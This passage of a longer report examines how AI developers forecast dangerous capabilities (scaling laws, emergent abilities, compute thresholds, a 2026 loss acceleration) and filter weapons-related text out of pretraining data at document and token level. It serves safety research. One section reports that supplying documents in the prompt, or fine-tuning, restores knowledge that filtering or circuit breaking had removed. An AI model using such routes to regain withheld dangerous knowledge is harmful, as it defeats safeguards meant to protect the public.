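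Suppose, with invented numbers, that A is 300, B is 4,000, α and β are both 1/3, and E is 0.5. A model with 1 billion parameters trained on 1 trillion tokens has a loss of 300/1,000 + 4,000/10,000 + 0.5 = 1.2. If the developer makes both the model and the data eight times larger, the first two terms halve and the loss is 0.85. Training takes roughly 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, so the larger model needs 64 times as much computation.

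The forecast becomes less reliable the further it reaches. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) fitted the formula to models of 4 to 34 million parameters, and the formula predicted the loss of models about ten times larger well. An accurate fit required trying 256 combinations of training settings at each size. With only four, no regular pattern appeared. Curves fitted to separate samples of runs diverged when extended much further, mainly because each sample gave a different estimate of E.

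### From loss to test scores

Bhagia and colleagues went on to predict test scores. They trained 16 small models, the largest with 1.3 billion parameters, and used them to forecast two much larger ones with 7 and 13 billion. The small models cost about 1% of the computing that the large ones did. The team first predicted each large model's "task loss", which measures how badly it predicts the correct answers to a test's questions, and then converted task loss into accuracy with an S-shaped curve. Averaged over eight tests, the errors were:

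| Prediction | 7 billion parameters | 13 billion parameters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Task loss | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Accuracy, given the true task loss | 3.7% | 3.5% |
| Accuracy, using both steps | 3.8 points | 4.2 points |

On four tests the forecasts were within about 2 points. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, they were more than 10 points too low for both models. The larger model scored 63.8%, and the forecast was 52.7%. An error like that on a test of dangerous knowledge could lead a developer to give a model an ability it would have chosen to leave out. The team had set aside two other tests beforehand because the small models' scores did not rise steadily with size.

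The S-shaped curve explains part of the difficulty. To continue the invented example, suppose accuracy on a test with four answer choices is

0.25 + 0.75 / (1 + e^(10 × (L − 0.7)))

where L is now the task loss. The small model, with a loss of 1.2, scores 25.5%, which nobody could tell apart from guessing. The large model, with a loss of 0.85, scores 39%. If its true loss is 5% lower than predicted, it scores 44%. The small model's score gives almost no warning of either result, so the developer has to rely on the loss.

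Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, argue that predicting in two steps compounds the errors. They predict accuracy directly from training compute, with a formula in which the negative logarithm of accuracy shrinks as a power of compute. Their average error across twelve tests was 2 points, although it reached 5.6 points on a set of mathematics problems. However, the largest model they forecast used only 6.7 times as much compute as the models they fitted the formula to. They also fitted it only to runs that scored at least 5 points above chance, so a developer can't use the method in this form to forecast an ability that its small models don't have yet.

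Both experiments forecast the performance of models straight out of pretraining, and Bhagia and colleagues stopped before midtraining, but users get a model that has also been through the later stages. To see how much those stages matter, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, collected scores for thousands of post-trained models and estimated a score close to the best that developers had reached at each level of pretraining compute. On tests that depend heavily on knowledge, models fresh from pretraining were already close to that score, and it stayed about the same between generations of models. In mathematics they were far below it, and it kept rising. By analogy, a developer can probably forecast what a model will know about pathogens better than how well it will carry out a cyberattack, which depends more on reasoning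 and practice.

### From test scores to help for an attacker

No standard formula covers the last step. The closest thing to an error figure comes from programming. In one of METR's *Notes*, from March 2026, researchers asked software maintainers to judge code changes that recent AI agents had written and that had passed a well-known benchmark's automatic tests. The maintainers would have rejected about half of them. A score on WMDP could overstate a model's usefulness to a novice in the same way.

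Scores can also understate the danger. METR's researchers warn against taking the benchmark's results at face value when nobody has worked to improve the agents' performance or given them feedback. A determined attacker would do both, and might add tools or documents that the test did not allow.

The most direct evidence would come from a randomised trial in which some participants attempt a safe laboratory task with the model's help and others without it. But a trial requires a finished model, so before training, the developer can only estimate from its previous model's results how much more the next one would help.

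### Whether abilities appear suddenly

Average loss is predictable partly because errors on millions of tokens largely cancel out and no single subject counts for much. A model could therefore become far better at one kind of virology question without a visible change in its overall loss. A multiple-choice score also depends on how much probability the model gives to each wrong answer, which the loss on the correct answer doesn't measure.

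*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tests from an earlier study. As loss fell, scores improved smoothly and predictably on 18 of them (39%). On the others, scores got worse, rose and then fell, jumped about, showed no trend, or stayed flat and then shot up. The pattern could also change with the set-up. One common-sense test gave a clean trend in one study and an irregular one in another that offered fewer answer choices. The 39% comes from one study's models, so the share could be quite different for a modern developer's own tests.

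Researchers disagree about the cases where scores rise suddenly. Wei and colleagues reported in 2022 that on some tasks models perform near chance until they reach a certain size and then improve sharply. Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that this often comes from how researchers score the task, which can make steady improvement look sudden. Suppose a task has ten steps and a model earns credit only if it gets all ten right. A model that gets each step right 50% of the time succeeds about once in a thousand attempts. At 80% per step it succeeds 11% of the time, and at 95% it succeeds 60% of the time.

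Du and colleagues argued in 2024 that some sudden jumps in ability are real and occur when a model's loss falls below a particular level. Lourie, Hu and Cho report that later work also found abilities that appeared suddenly even after researchers changed the scoring.

If Schaeffer and colleagues are right about a given ability, a developer can forecast it by measuring the separate steps in small models. The danger can still rise suddenly, because someone trying to produce a pathogen needs every step to work. An all-or-nothing score on the whole task may therefore reflect the harm best. But a developer that tests only whole tasks could see almost no sign of the ability in one model and a serious problem in the next.

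### Other evidence available before training

A developer can train pairs of small models, one with the suspect data and one without, to test whether the data makes a difference. A scaling curve can't show this. But the comparison is hard to extend to large models. Lourie, Cho and colleagues point out that models with equal loss tend to have equal abilities only if they trained on the same data. A developer that changes the data therefore has to measure the dangerous ability directly, and small models may be too weak to show it. The effect of filtering also changes with model size.

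A less expensive method is to survey the data by running a classifier over the planned training set and reading a sample of the documents it flags. If thousands of documents describe a procedure, the model will probably learn it. If none do, the model might still infer the procedure from related material, or a user might supply it later. A survey is therefore more useful for forecasting what a model will know than what it will be able to do.

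*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) compares six methods for forecasting how well models will perform as agents, which carry out long tasks with tools. Some methods predict a benchmark score directly from compute or release date. Others first predict a general measure of ability, such as a rating based on people's preferences between models, and convert it into a score. The researchers backtested the methods, making forecasts with only the data available at an earlier date and comparing them with what happened. Any developer with a few generations of its own models could backtest forecasts of a dangerous ability in the same way.

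Forecasters use expert estimates where other evidence is missing, especially to judge what harm a test score implies. An expert in biological weapons may know which part of the work defeats most novices, and so which test result should worry the developer. Experts are less likely to know when a model will reach that result. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky complaining that nobody predicted which abilities would arrive at which level of loss.

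### Compute thresholds

A developer who uses a compute threshold can skip most of this work. The developer estimates training compute as 6 × N × D and compares it with a fixed number, such as the 10^25 operations in the EU's AI Act. The 13-billion-parameter model that Bhagia and colleagues forecast took 3.9 × 10^23 operations, about a twenty-fifth of that. Zhang and colleagues found stable limits on knowledge tests, which gives some support to the idea that compute bounds the knowledge a model can have.

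The main criticism of compute thresholds is that developers have found ways to make models more capable besides scaling up pretraining. In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) argued that laws in several countries largely assumed progress would come from that scaling, just as companies were turning to other methods, such as letting a model reason for longer before it answers. Developers also keep learning to get more from the same amount of computing, so a fixed threshold corresponds to increasingly capable models over time.

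A compute threshold also cannot help a developer decide which subject to remove from the training data, because training on virology papers takes as many operations as training on the same amount of other text.

### When the trend breaks

Most of these methods assume that the next model will continue a trend. Figures that OpenAI's chief scientist released in November 2026 show that a trend can end abruptly. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) published the loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5 and proposed that developers use loss as a shared measure in safety standards. OpenAI tested 13 models on a fixed sample of its own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the results for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

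The difference matters because new capabilities came with the lower loss. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) reports that GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91, and that a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities between 0.70 and 0.68. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take 2.7 years at the old rate but less than five months at the new one. A developer that planned its filtering around the old trend would have started much too late.

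A pseudonymous commenter on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026), suggests in *gw's Shortform* that the break came when OpenAI solved a problem that had kept it from scaling up pretraining for two years, so that two years of research took effect at once. If so, OpenAI could have foreseen the break, but outsiders who had only the curve could not. Mowshowitz reports the philosopher Toby Ord's worry that the curve's shape comes from how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admits the test sample was small.

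Trends in ability can also change abruptly while loss stays about the same. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, have similar losses, and that nearly all of OpenAI's progress between them came from post-training and the move to reasoning models. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, largely because of reinforcement learning. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, agrees that loss can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but notes that loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows.

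The research group Epoch AI found that the best score on its capabilities index grew almost twice as fast from April 2024 as in the two years before. But in a comment on LessWrong, nostalgebraist observed that OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. Either company would have misjudged its own next model by relying on the industry-wide trend.

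Epoch AI looked for the speed-up in four measures and found it in only three. The exception was a set of unusual machine-learning problems on which models got five attempts and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning had not focused on that kind of work. If so, a forecast should account for which tasks the developer plans to train on, because a dangerous skill that is not among them may improve more slowly than the trend.

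Loss broke from its trend in 2026, but two broad capability indexes did not. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's hypothesis that this happened because models differ in how much they gain from producing more output before they finish. A developer would need to know how much its next model gains this way to forecast danger from its loss.

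### The record of past forecasts

The best-known successful forecast was of a useful ability. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's results on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, by extrapolating from models trained with as little as a thousandth of the computing power. Krajewski and colleagues note that average performance followed a smooth trend even though success on individual problems sometimes fell as models grew. Predicting whether a model could help with one particular attack is more like predicting its success on an individual problem than predicting its average.

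The nearest case for dangerous abilities is in biology. In June 2025, OpenAI said it expected its upcoming models to reach its High threshold for biology. In July, it treated one of them, ChatGPT agent, as having reached that threshold, but did so as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. The company's decision therefore matched its forecast, but doesn't show whether the forecast was right about the model's ability.

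Pachocki observed the link between a loss of 0.76 and new mathematics afterwards. His expectation for a loss of 0.70 and below is a forecast, but "transformative" could describe a cure or a weapon. A developer would need a much more specific forecast to choose what to filter.

### How certain a developer needs to be

A false alarm means withholding an ability that would not have reached a dangerous level, or that safeguards could have handled. A miss means training a dangerous ability without planning for it. The irreversibility rule reflects the fact that a developer can usually correct a false alarm later, but cannot correct a miss once it has published the model's weights.

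The worked example on choosing a rule, which uses invented numbers, shows how this affects the certainty required. Withholding the pathogen ability cost $200 million a year in lost uses, whether or not the forecast of danger was right. If the weights were open, withholding it saved $300 million a year in expected damage if the ability was as dangerous as the developer feared, and nothing if there was no danger. Withholding was then worthwhile only if the forecast had more than a two-in-three chance of being right.

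That figure depends heavily on the stakes. If the ability would add 1% to the yearly probability of catastrophe instead of 0.1%, withholding it saves $3 billion, and a 7% chance is enough to justify doing so. With closed weights and the original 0.1%, withholding costs more than it saves, so it would not be justified even if the forecast were certain.

A developer that wants to withhold an ability because of a forecast should give a probability that the model will cross a stated threshold after post-training and with the tools that users will have. It should backtest the method on its earlier models and report how often the forecasts were too low. It must also show that the model would cross the threshold because of the data it plans to remove. Otherwise, filtering could fail to reduce the danger even if the forecast is accurate. This may happen in cybersecurity, where models have become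 better at attacks without training aimed at them. Both the forecast and the effect of filtering are easier to establish for biological facts, since the developer can count the relevant documents and scores on knowledge tests have risen fairly steadily with compute.

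## Filtering documents out of the training data

A developer can remove text from its training data before training starts if it expects that text to teach its next model something dangerous. Constantin (2026) reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the Chinese company Moonshot cut hacking data before releasing the weights of its latest model. Companies seldom publish what they removed, how they found it or how much difference it made, so the best evidence on removing whole documents comes from two studies from August 2025. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes an Anthropic experiment in filtering out material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues removed documents on dual-use biology.

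Both teams followed roughly the same procedure. They defined the subject, collected examples, built a classifier, chose a cut-off, and replaced the documents they removed. Then they compared a model trained on the filtered text with an otherwise identical model trained on the original text.

### Defining the subject and labelling examples

The definition of harmful content determines what the model will be ignorant of. According to *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026), a list of keywords is not enough because dangerous and harmless science share vocabulary and concepts. Chen and colleagues wrote a description of the harmful content they wanted to catch. O'Brien and colleagues used WMDP's biology questions as their target instead of writing their own definition. They acknowledge that a developer of a real product would have to decide for itself which borderline content to filter.

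*Position* (2026) raises a political objection, warning that alignment researchers are building tools for censors because a developer can use the same methods to suppress anything it considers unwanted. For example, a developer could use a keyword list to remove a particular historical event or a classifier to remove a viewpoint. Outsiders could check for this more easily if developers published their definitions, but a precise list of dangerous topics might also help an attacker. O'Brien and colleagues released their code and models but withheld the documents they had removed and blacked out the criteria in their labelling instructions.

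A classifier learns the definition from labelled examples. O'Brien and colleagues started with the collections that accompany WMDP, which contain 24,453 research papers on the forget domain and 66,360 on general biology. But the web also has news stories, lecture notes and exam questions, and a classifier trained only on papers might miss the same facts in a transcript.

The team therefore had a language model rewrite each dangerous paper as an article, a lecture and an exam. The team also added harmless examples from other fields, such as economics and law. It had a larger language model label about 75,000 web documents, with instructions to count borderline cases as dangerous. The classifier's final training set had 198,184 examples, about a third of them dangerous.

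### A cheap screen and a more careful classifier

The pretraining data in *Deep Ignorance* contained about 410 million documents, and running a good classifier over that many takes a lot of computing. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), which aimed to select text rich in facts, calculated that a classifier with 8 billion parameters would need more than 200,000 processor-hours to go through its whole corpus. Adding filters that need less computing before the classifier cut the total more than tenfold and still kept about 95% of the relevant documents.

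O'Brien and colleagues used a keyword list as their first screen. A language model extracted scientific terms from the dangerous papers, then confirmed in a second pass that each term was relevant to biological risk. The team then dropped terms that were too common in general biology. The final list had 6,178 terms, including "filoviruses" and "canarypox virus" but also "microcephaly" and "bioinformatics". Documents with two or more of these terms went on to the classifier, and the rest, nearly 92% of the pretraining documents, went straight into the training set. Searching for words takes so little computing that the team left it out when estimating how much computing the filtering required.

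Such a screen can be judged by its recall, the share of dangerous documents it catches, and its precision, the share of flagged documents that are dangerous. On a test set that included web text, the keyword list had a recall of 98% and a precision of 44%, so more than half of the documents it flagged were harmless.

The classifier was ModernBERT-Large, a small language model that gives each document a score between 0 and 1. O'Brien and colleagues give the example of a sentence advising people to cover their coughs so as not to spread pathogens. The word "pathogens" is on the list, but the classifier should classify the advice as harmless.

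The developer then has to choose a cut-off. O'Brien and colleagues mostly used 0.0105 instead of the obvious 0.5, because they preferred losing harmless text to leaving dangerous text in. At 0.0105, the filter removes a document even if the classifier gives it only about a 1% chance of being dangerous. This removed 5% of the midtraining documents, compared with 2% at 0.5. In their strictest setting, they skipped the classifier and removed everything the keyword list flagged, which was 8.42% of the pretraining documents and 9.36% of the midtraining documents.

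### The arithmetic of rare targets

Filters remove so much harmless text because dangerous documents are rare. In an invented example, a developer wants to remove 1,000 dangerous documents from a corpus of a million. A filter that catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless documents would remove 950 dangerous documents and 9,990 harmless ones.

| | Removed | Kept |
| --- | --- | --- |
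| Targets | 950 | 50 |
| Harmless documents | 9,990 | 989,010 |

The filter is wrong about only 1% of the harmless documents, but there are 999 times as many of them as there are targets. Only 8.7% of what it removes is dangerous. *PhreshPhish* (2025), a paper on detecting fraudulent websites, gives the general formula:

precision = R × r / (R × r + F × (1 − r))

R is recall, F is the share of harmless documents that the filter wrongly flags, and r is the share of all documents that are dangerous, which here is 0.001. If the developer had tested the same filter on a sample with equal numbers of dangerous and harmless documents, r would have been 0.5 and the precision 99%. A developer that relied on this test would expect the filter to remove almost no harmless text.

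The filter removes only 1% of the harmless text, but the losses are concentrated in the subjects closest to the target. Suppose the corpus has 20,000 harmless documents about biology, and 9,000 of the 9,990 false alarms are among them. The filter then removes 45% of the harmless biology documents.

Running a low-compute screen before the classifier saves a lot of computing. Suppose the screen catches 98% of the targets and flags 5% of the harmless documents. The classifier then has about 51,000 documents to process instead of a million. If the classifier catches 97% of the targets that reach it and wrongly flags 20% of the harmless documents that do, the results almost exactly match the table above. But the 20 targets that the screen missed never reach the classifier, so the screen needs very high recall.

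The developer can also lower the cut-off. If this raises recall to 99% but increases the false-alarm rate to 8%, the filter removes 990 targets and 79,920 harmless documents. It catches 40 more targets but removes almost 70,000 more harmless documents, or about 1,750 for each extra target. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what the 40 documents contain. They might be news stories that repeat facts the filter has already removed, or one of them might be a review article that explains the whole subject.

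A developer will also struggle to find out how many targets its filter missed. In the original example, 50 remain among 989,060 documents, so an expert would have to read almost 20,000 documents, on average, to find one. O'Brien and colleagues did not measure their filters' accuracy on the real training data because labelling enough of it would have been too difficult. They inferred from the models' low scores on the dangerous subject that the filters had high recall.

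### Why the best classifier made a worse filter

Chen and colleagues tried several ways of recognising dangerous documents:

- They fine-tuned a small language model on labelled examples.
- They gave a much larger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, their written description and asked it to flag documents that matched.
- They compared an ordinary model with one specialised in weapons material, and flagged a document if the specialised model predicted its text much better.
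- They trained FastText, a very cheap classifier that looks at pairs of neighbouring words.
- They searched for names on a list of terms connected with these weapons.

The team had no labelled documents to test these methods on, so it generated some. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote harmless documents by answering chemistry and biology questions from MMLU, a broad exam-style test. A version of the model trained only to be helpful wrote harmful ones by answering WMDP questions. The team then calculated an F1 score, an average of precision and recall that is high only if both are high, for every method except the list of names, which the team had designed to catch only some of the harmful content. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored highest at 0.96, followed by the small fine-tuned model at 0.94.

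Claude 3.5 Sonnet was too expensive to run on the whole corpus, so the team used the small model for the main scan. They also tried a two-step filter that combined the two models. Based on the F1 scores, this filter should have worked at least as well as the small model alone, but models trained on its output scored slightly higher on WMDP than models trained on unfiltered text. Adding the list of names made no consistent difference, so the team used the small model by itself.

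Chen and colleagues suggest two explanations. One is that real web documents differ from the synthetic ones. A model's answer to an exam question is short and stays on the subject, whereas a web page might mention a useful procedure halfway through a discussion of something else. The other is that harm is hard to define in a prompt, and a fine-tuned model can learn finer distinctions from examples. There may also be a simpler reason. If Claude 3.5 Sonnet reviewed only documents the small model had flagged, it could put documents back into the training set but not remove more, and it may have put back the informative ones.

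The developers of AliceAI-Foundation had a similar experience when selecting text for quality. Their classifiers with 0.5 billion and 8 billion parameters had similar test scores but ranked documents very differently. The smaller one had been rejecting valuable text.

Another weakness of F1 is that it depends on how common the targets are. The invented filter above would have an F1 of 0.97 on an evenly mixed sample and 0.16 on the full corpus. A developer choosing between filters should therefore train small models on the output of each one and see what they learn, as Chen and colleagues did. This takes far more compute than scoring a test set, but they would have chosen the wrong filter if they had relied on test-set scores.

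### Replacing the text and training a twin

Removing documents also makes the training set smaller. If the filtered model then did worse on a test, the developer couldn't tell whether the cause was the missing dangerous material or the smaller amount of training text. Chen and colleagues avoided this by drawing the filtered set from a larger pool, so that both models trained on the same number of examples. O'Brien and colleagues trained their filtered models on some of the remaining text a second time, to match the unfiltered model's total of 550 billion tokens.

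The choice of text to replace the filtered documents also matters. Most of what O'Brien and colleagues removed from the midtraining data was scientific papers, so replacing them with general web text would have left the model with less science overall. In one version, they used documents that the keyword list had flagged but the classifier had cleared. These were mostly harmless documents on topics close to the forget domain, which is the text a developer would most like to keep.

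All the *Deep Ignorance* models had 6.9 billion parameters and the same training settings, so differences between them should come from the data. The team also wanted the unfiltered model to know enough biology for the effect of filtering to be measurable, so they included extra scientific text in midtraining and kept training until that model scored above 50% on WMDP's biology questions.

A filtered model might also do badly on a test because the filter removed text that resembled it, leaving the model unfamiliar with multiple-choice questions. To check this, O'Brien and colleagues further trained both a filtered and an unfiltered model on almost 100,000 harmless multiple-choice documents. Each model gained about 2 points. The gap between them stayed the same, so unfamiliarity with the format could not explain it.

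One run of this size took about five days on 128 processors, and the computing contract for all of the project's pretraining cost $476,000. A developer of a leading model can't afford to train a second full-size model just to measure a filter's effect, so it has to rely on smaller models.

### How much knowledge the filters removed

In Anthropic's experiment, accuracy on WMDP fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Chen and colleagues describe this as a 33% reduction, because they measure from the 25% that a model would score by guessing:

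- The unfiltered model was 33.7 − 25 = 8.7 points above chance.
- The filtered model was 30.8 − 25 = 5.8 points above chance.
- 5.8 / 8.7 = 0.67, so the filtered model kept two thirds of the advantage and lost one third.

Subtracting chance is reasonable, but a reader could easily take the 33% to mean that the score fell by a third, when it fell by 2.9 points. If each model guessed at random when it didn't know an answer, the unfiltered model knew only about 12% of the answers and the filtered model only about 8%.

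The percentage is also uncertain because it is a ratio of two small numbers. Chen and colleagues give a margin of 0.4 points on each score. If those errors are independent, the reduction is 33%, plus or minus about 6 percentage points. They also tried a range of cut-offs and reported the result for one, so the effect might well be smaller if the experiment were repeated.

O'Brien and colleagues found a larger reduction. On all of WMDP's biology questions, the unfiltered model scored 52.8% and the model with the strictest filter scored 39.9%, a 46% reduction by Anthropic's formula. The comparison is rough because the Anthropic team measured several kinds of weapons knowledge and its unfiltered model had less of this knowledge.

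EleutherAI, the non-profit research group that trained the models, lists the results for each filter on its page *deep-ignorance-unfiltered*. The multiple-choice column leaves out questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone. In the fill-in version, the model doesn't see the answer choices. The researchers calculate the probability the model assigns to each of the four answers and count the most probable as its choice, so random guessing would still score 25%.

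| Filter in pretraining | Filter in midtraining | WMDP biology, multiple choice | WMDP biology, fill-in | MMLU | Average of four general tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.1% |
| Classifier, cut-off 0.5 | Classifier, cut-off 0.5 | 38.0% | 29.4% | 44.1% | 55.8% |
| Classifier, cut-off 0.0105 | Classifier, cut-off 0.0105 | 35.3% | 25.7% | 43.9% | 57.4% |
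| Keywords only | Classifier, cut-off 0.0105 | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |
| Keywords only | Keywords only | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |

Every filter reduced the weapons-related scores. With the three stricter filters, the fill-in scores were close to chance, while the multiple-choice scores stayed about 10 points above it. Some of those 10 points may come from skill at multiple-choice tests, but the filtered models could also have kept some knowledge of the subject.

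The gentlest filter removed only 0.94% of the pretraining documents, about a ninth of what the keyword list removed, yet achieved roughly 60% of the reduction. One would expect this if the documents the classifier scores highest contain most of the knowledge. Each row describes only one model, though, so differences of a point or two between filters may be due to chance.

The models may know more about the wider subject than these results suggest. O'Brien and colleagues built their filter using papers that included the ones experts had drawn on to write the WMDP questions. The filter was therefore especially good at finding text that would help a model answer those questions. Anthropic's team also used WMDP questions, both to generate the documents for comparing classifiers and to measure the final result. A test written independently of the filter would be more convincing.

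### The harmless knowledge that went with it

In *Deep Ignorance*, the losses on general tests were small, with MMLU scores falling by between 0.1 and 1.7 points. The average of the four general tests rose with some filters, but mostly because of LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. LAMBADA scores were erratic even without filtering. The unfiltered model went from 63% before midtraining to 47% after it, so the gains are poor evidence that filtering improves a model.

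Chen and colleagues found no significant loss of performance in prose, code, mathematics, general knowledge, or ordinary chemistry and biology at the cut-off they chose. When they filtered too aggressively, performance fell most in chemistry and biology.

The filters in *Deep Ignorance* removed a lot of harmless text, including a news story about oil prices during the pandemic and an encyclopedia article about a college basketball tournament cancelled because of Covid. Most of the discarded documents that the team sampled from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, also seemed to have been removed by mistake. O'Brien and colleagues were surprised that losing so much text did so little damage, and concluded that developers should worry more about filtering too little than too much.

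That conclusion is reasonable for a model's general abilities. It is less certain for virology and neighbouring fields, because the team left virology and medical genetics out of its test of harmless biology. Filtering could make a model much less useful to a vaccine researcher without lowering any of these scores. The models were also small and lightly trained by commercial standards, and had not been post-trained, so the experiments can't show whether a filtered model would be worse at long research tasks.

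Removing a whole document also wastes any text in it that isn't about the subject. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports an experiment in which a classifier flagged 18% of documents as medical, but only half of the tokens in those documents were medical.

Filtering takes little computing compared with training. O'Brien and colleagues estimate that building and running their most compute-intensive filter took 0.83% as much computing as training the model. About half of that went into generating examples for the classifier, and a developer could reuse those examples. The percentage should be lower for larger models, because training them takes more computing per token, while filtering takes the same amount.

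### When someone supplies the missing text

Filtering keeps facts out of the weights, but a model can still get them from its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 new multiple-choice questions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote each question from the abstract of a different paper in the forget domain. An expert should be able to answer without the abstract, while a non-expert should find the question hard without it and trivial with it.

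In the closed-book version of the test, the models saw only the question, and the filtered models scored close to chance. In the open-book version, they also saw the abstract, and the filtered models did almost as well as the unfiltered one. The small remaining gap may mean that background knowledge helps a model use what it reads.

The filtered models kept their general reading ability, as their developers wanted, so filtering gives much less protection when a model can search the web or a user can paste in the right papers. The models were fairly resistant to fine-tuning on the missing subject, but supplying a document requires no training.

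However, the open-book test was easy. The researchers gave each model exactly the right abstract, while a real search might return papers that are irrelevant, contradictory or behind a paywall. The questions were also trivial for anyone who had the abstract. Answering them shows that a model can find a fact in a paragraph, but making a weapon would require choosing among many papers, combining them and noticing what is missing. A model without the background knowledge might do this badly, and the test did not measure it.

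Search might also matter less than it seems because, as O'Brien and colleagues argued, someone with a search tool could look up the information without the model. This argument was more persuasive in 2025, when people mostly used models to answer questions. An agent can now run hundreds of searches, read the results and work out how to apply them, which is much more than a novice could do with the same search tool. Filtering probably still helps when the information is hard to find or unpublished, or when neither the user nor the model knows what to look for.

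The team also tried combining filtering with circuit breaking, a form of further training that scrambles a model's internal processing when it encounters the forget domain. Models with both defences mostly failed the open-book test, unlike models with filtering alone. But when the researchers fine-tuned these models on the subject before giving them the abstracts, the models answered well again.

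A company that keeps its weights closed is in a better position, because it runs the search tool and can block pages about the forget domain or watch for suspicious searches. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can connect it to any search tool or collection of papers.

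## Filtering parts of documents, and the effect of model size

A filter that works on whole documents keeps or removes each one in full, even if it covers several subjects. But training corrects a model's prediction of every token, so the model can learn from one paragraph about a pathogen even if the rest of the document is about farming.

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (January 2026), Neil Rathi and Alec Radford tested filtering individual tokens instead of whole documents, with medicine as the subject to remove. Only about 23% of the documents in their web text contained no medical tokens, and in 37%, more than a tenth of the tokens were medical. One sample document praises a hydroponic farm for saving water and mentions in passing that it lowers the risk of E. coli and salmonella. A document filter must either keep the medical phrases or discard the text about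 farming along with them. Keeping such phrases can matter because models can learn from small fragments. GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, picked up basic French from English web pages that occasionally quoted a French sentence.

### Masking and removal

In token filtering, a classifier first marks every token that belongs to the forget domain. For example, it might mark "inserted the catheter" in "The nurse inserted the catheter and went to lunch."

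With loss masking, the marked words stay in the model's input, but its predictions of them don't affect training. The model isn't trained to produce "catheter", though it can use the word as context when it predicts "and went to lunch". With removal, the developer also replaces each marked token with a blank, so the input has a gap between "The nurse" and "and went to lunch".

Masking keeps sentences intact, which should help the model learn from the text around the marked words. But the model may still learn something about catheters, because knowing what they are helps it predict the next words. Removing the marked words prevents this but leaves the text full of gaps.

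### The experiment

Rathi and Radford trained models at six sizes, from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. At each size, they compared an unfiltered model with one trained with document filtering and two trained with token filtering (one masked the tokens and the other removed them). All the text came from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. They chose it because even their largest models did poorly on medical tests after training on ordinary web text, so a filter would have had no medical ability to remove.

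The researchers used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous capability, because models this small can't do anything dangerous enough to measure. They defined medicine to include clinical information, human physiology, disease, virology and medical genetics, but not public health, psychiatry, childcare or non-medical biochemistry. They wanted to remove medicine and keep the nearby subject of biology, much as a developer might want to remove methods for enhancing pathogens and keep the rest of microbiology.

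To compare token and document filtering fairly, they trained 521-million-parameter models with many different cut-offs, removing between 3% and 50% of all tokens. For the same loss on medical papers, token filtering gave a lower loss on biology papers than document filtering did.

### Compute slowdown

Loss is hard to interpret, so the two researchers converted it into computing power. Compute slowdown is the computing used to train the filtered model, divided by the computing an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally badly:

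slowdown = C_filtered / C_unfiltered

Suppose a developer uses 1,000 units of computing to train a filtered model, which ends up with a medical loss of 3.0. If unfiltered models reach 3.0 after only 10 units, the slowdown is 100, meaning the filtered model needed 100 times as much computing to do equally well on medicine.

For the largest models, the slowdown on medical text was over 7,000 with token removal and about 30 with document filtering.

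Those numbers are less extreme than they look, because loss falls slowly as computing grows. If an unfiltered model's loss is proportional to C^(−α), then

slowdown = (L_filtered / L_unfiltered)^(1/α)

where both losses are for models trained with the same computing. With an invented α of 0.05, a slowdown of 7,000 means that the filtered model's medical loss is about 56% higher, and a slowdown of 30 means that it is about 19% higher.

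The slowdowns may be easier to understand as differences in model size. These models were trained on an amount of text proportional to their size, so training compute grew with the square of the number of parameters. A slowdown of 30 makes a filtered model with 1.8 billion parameters about as good at predicting medical text as an unfiltered one with 330 million, and a slowdown of 7,000 makes it comparable to one with about 22 million. The smallest model in the main series is larger than that, so the 7,000 figure apparently depends on extrapolating the unfiltered curve below the sizes measured. I trust the large difference between the two methods more than the exact figure.

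Filtering also has to start early. In models of up to 521 million parameters, waiting until 40% of the way through training to start masking made it about ten times less effective.

### Answers to medical questions

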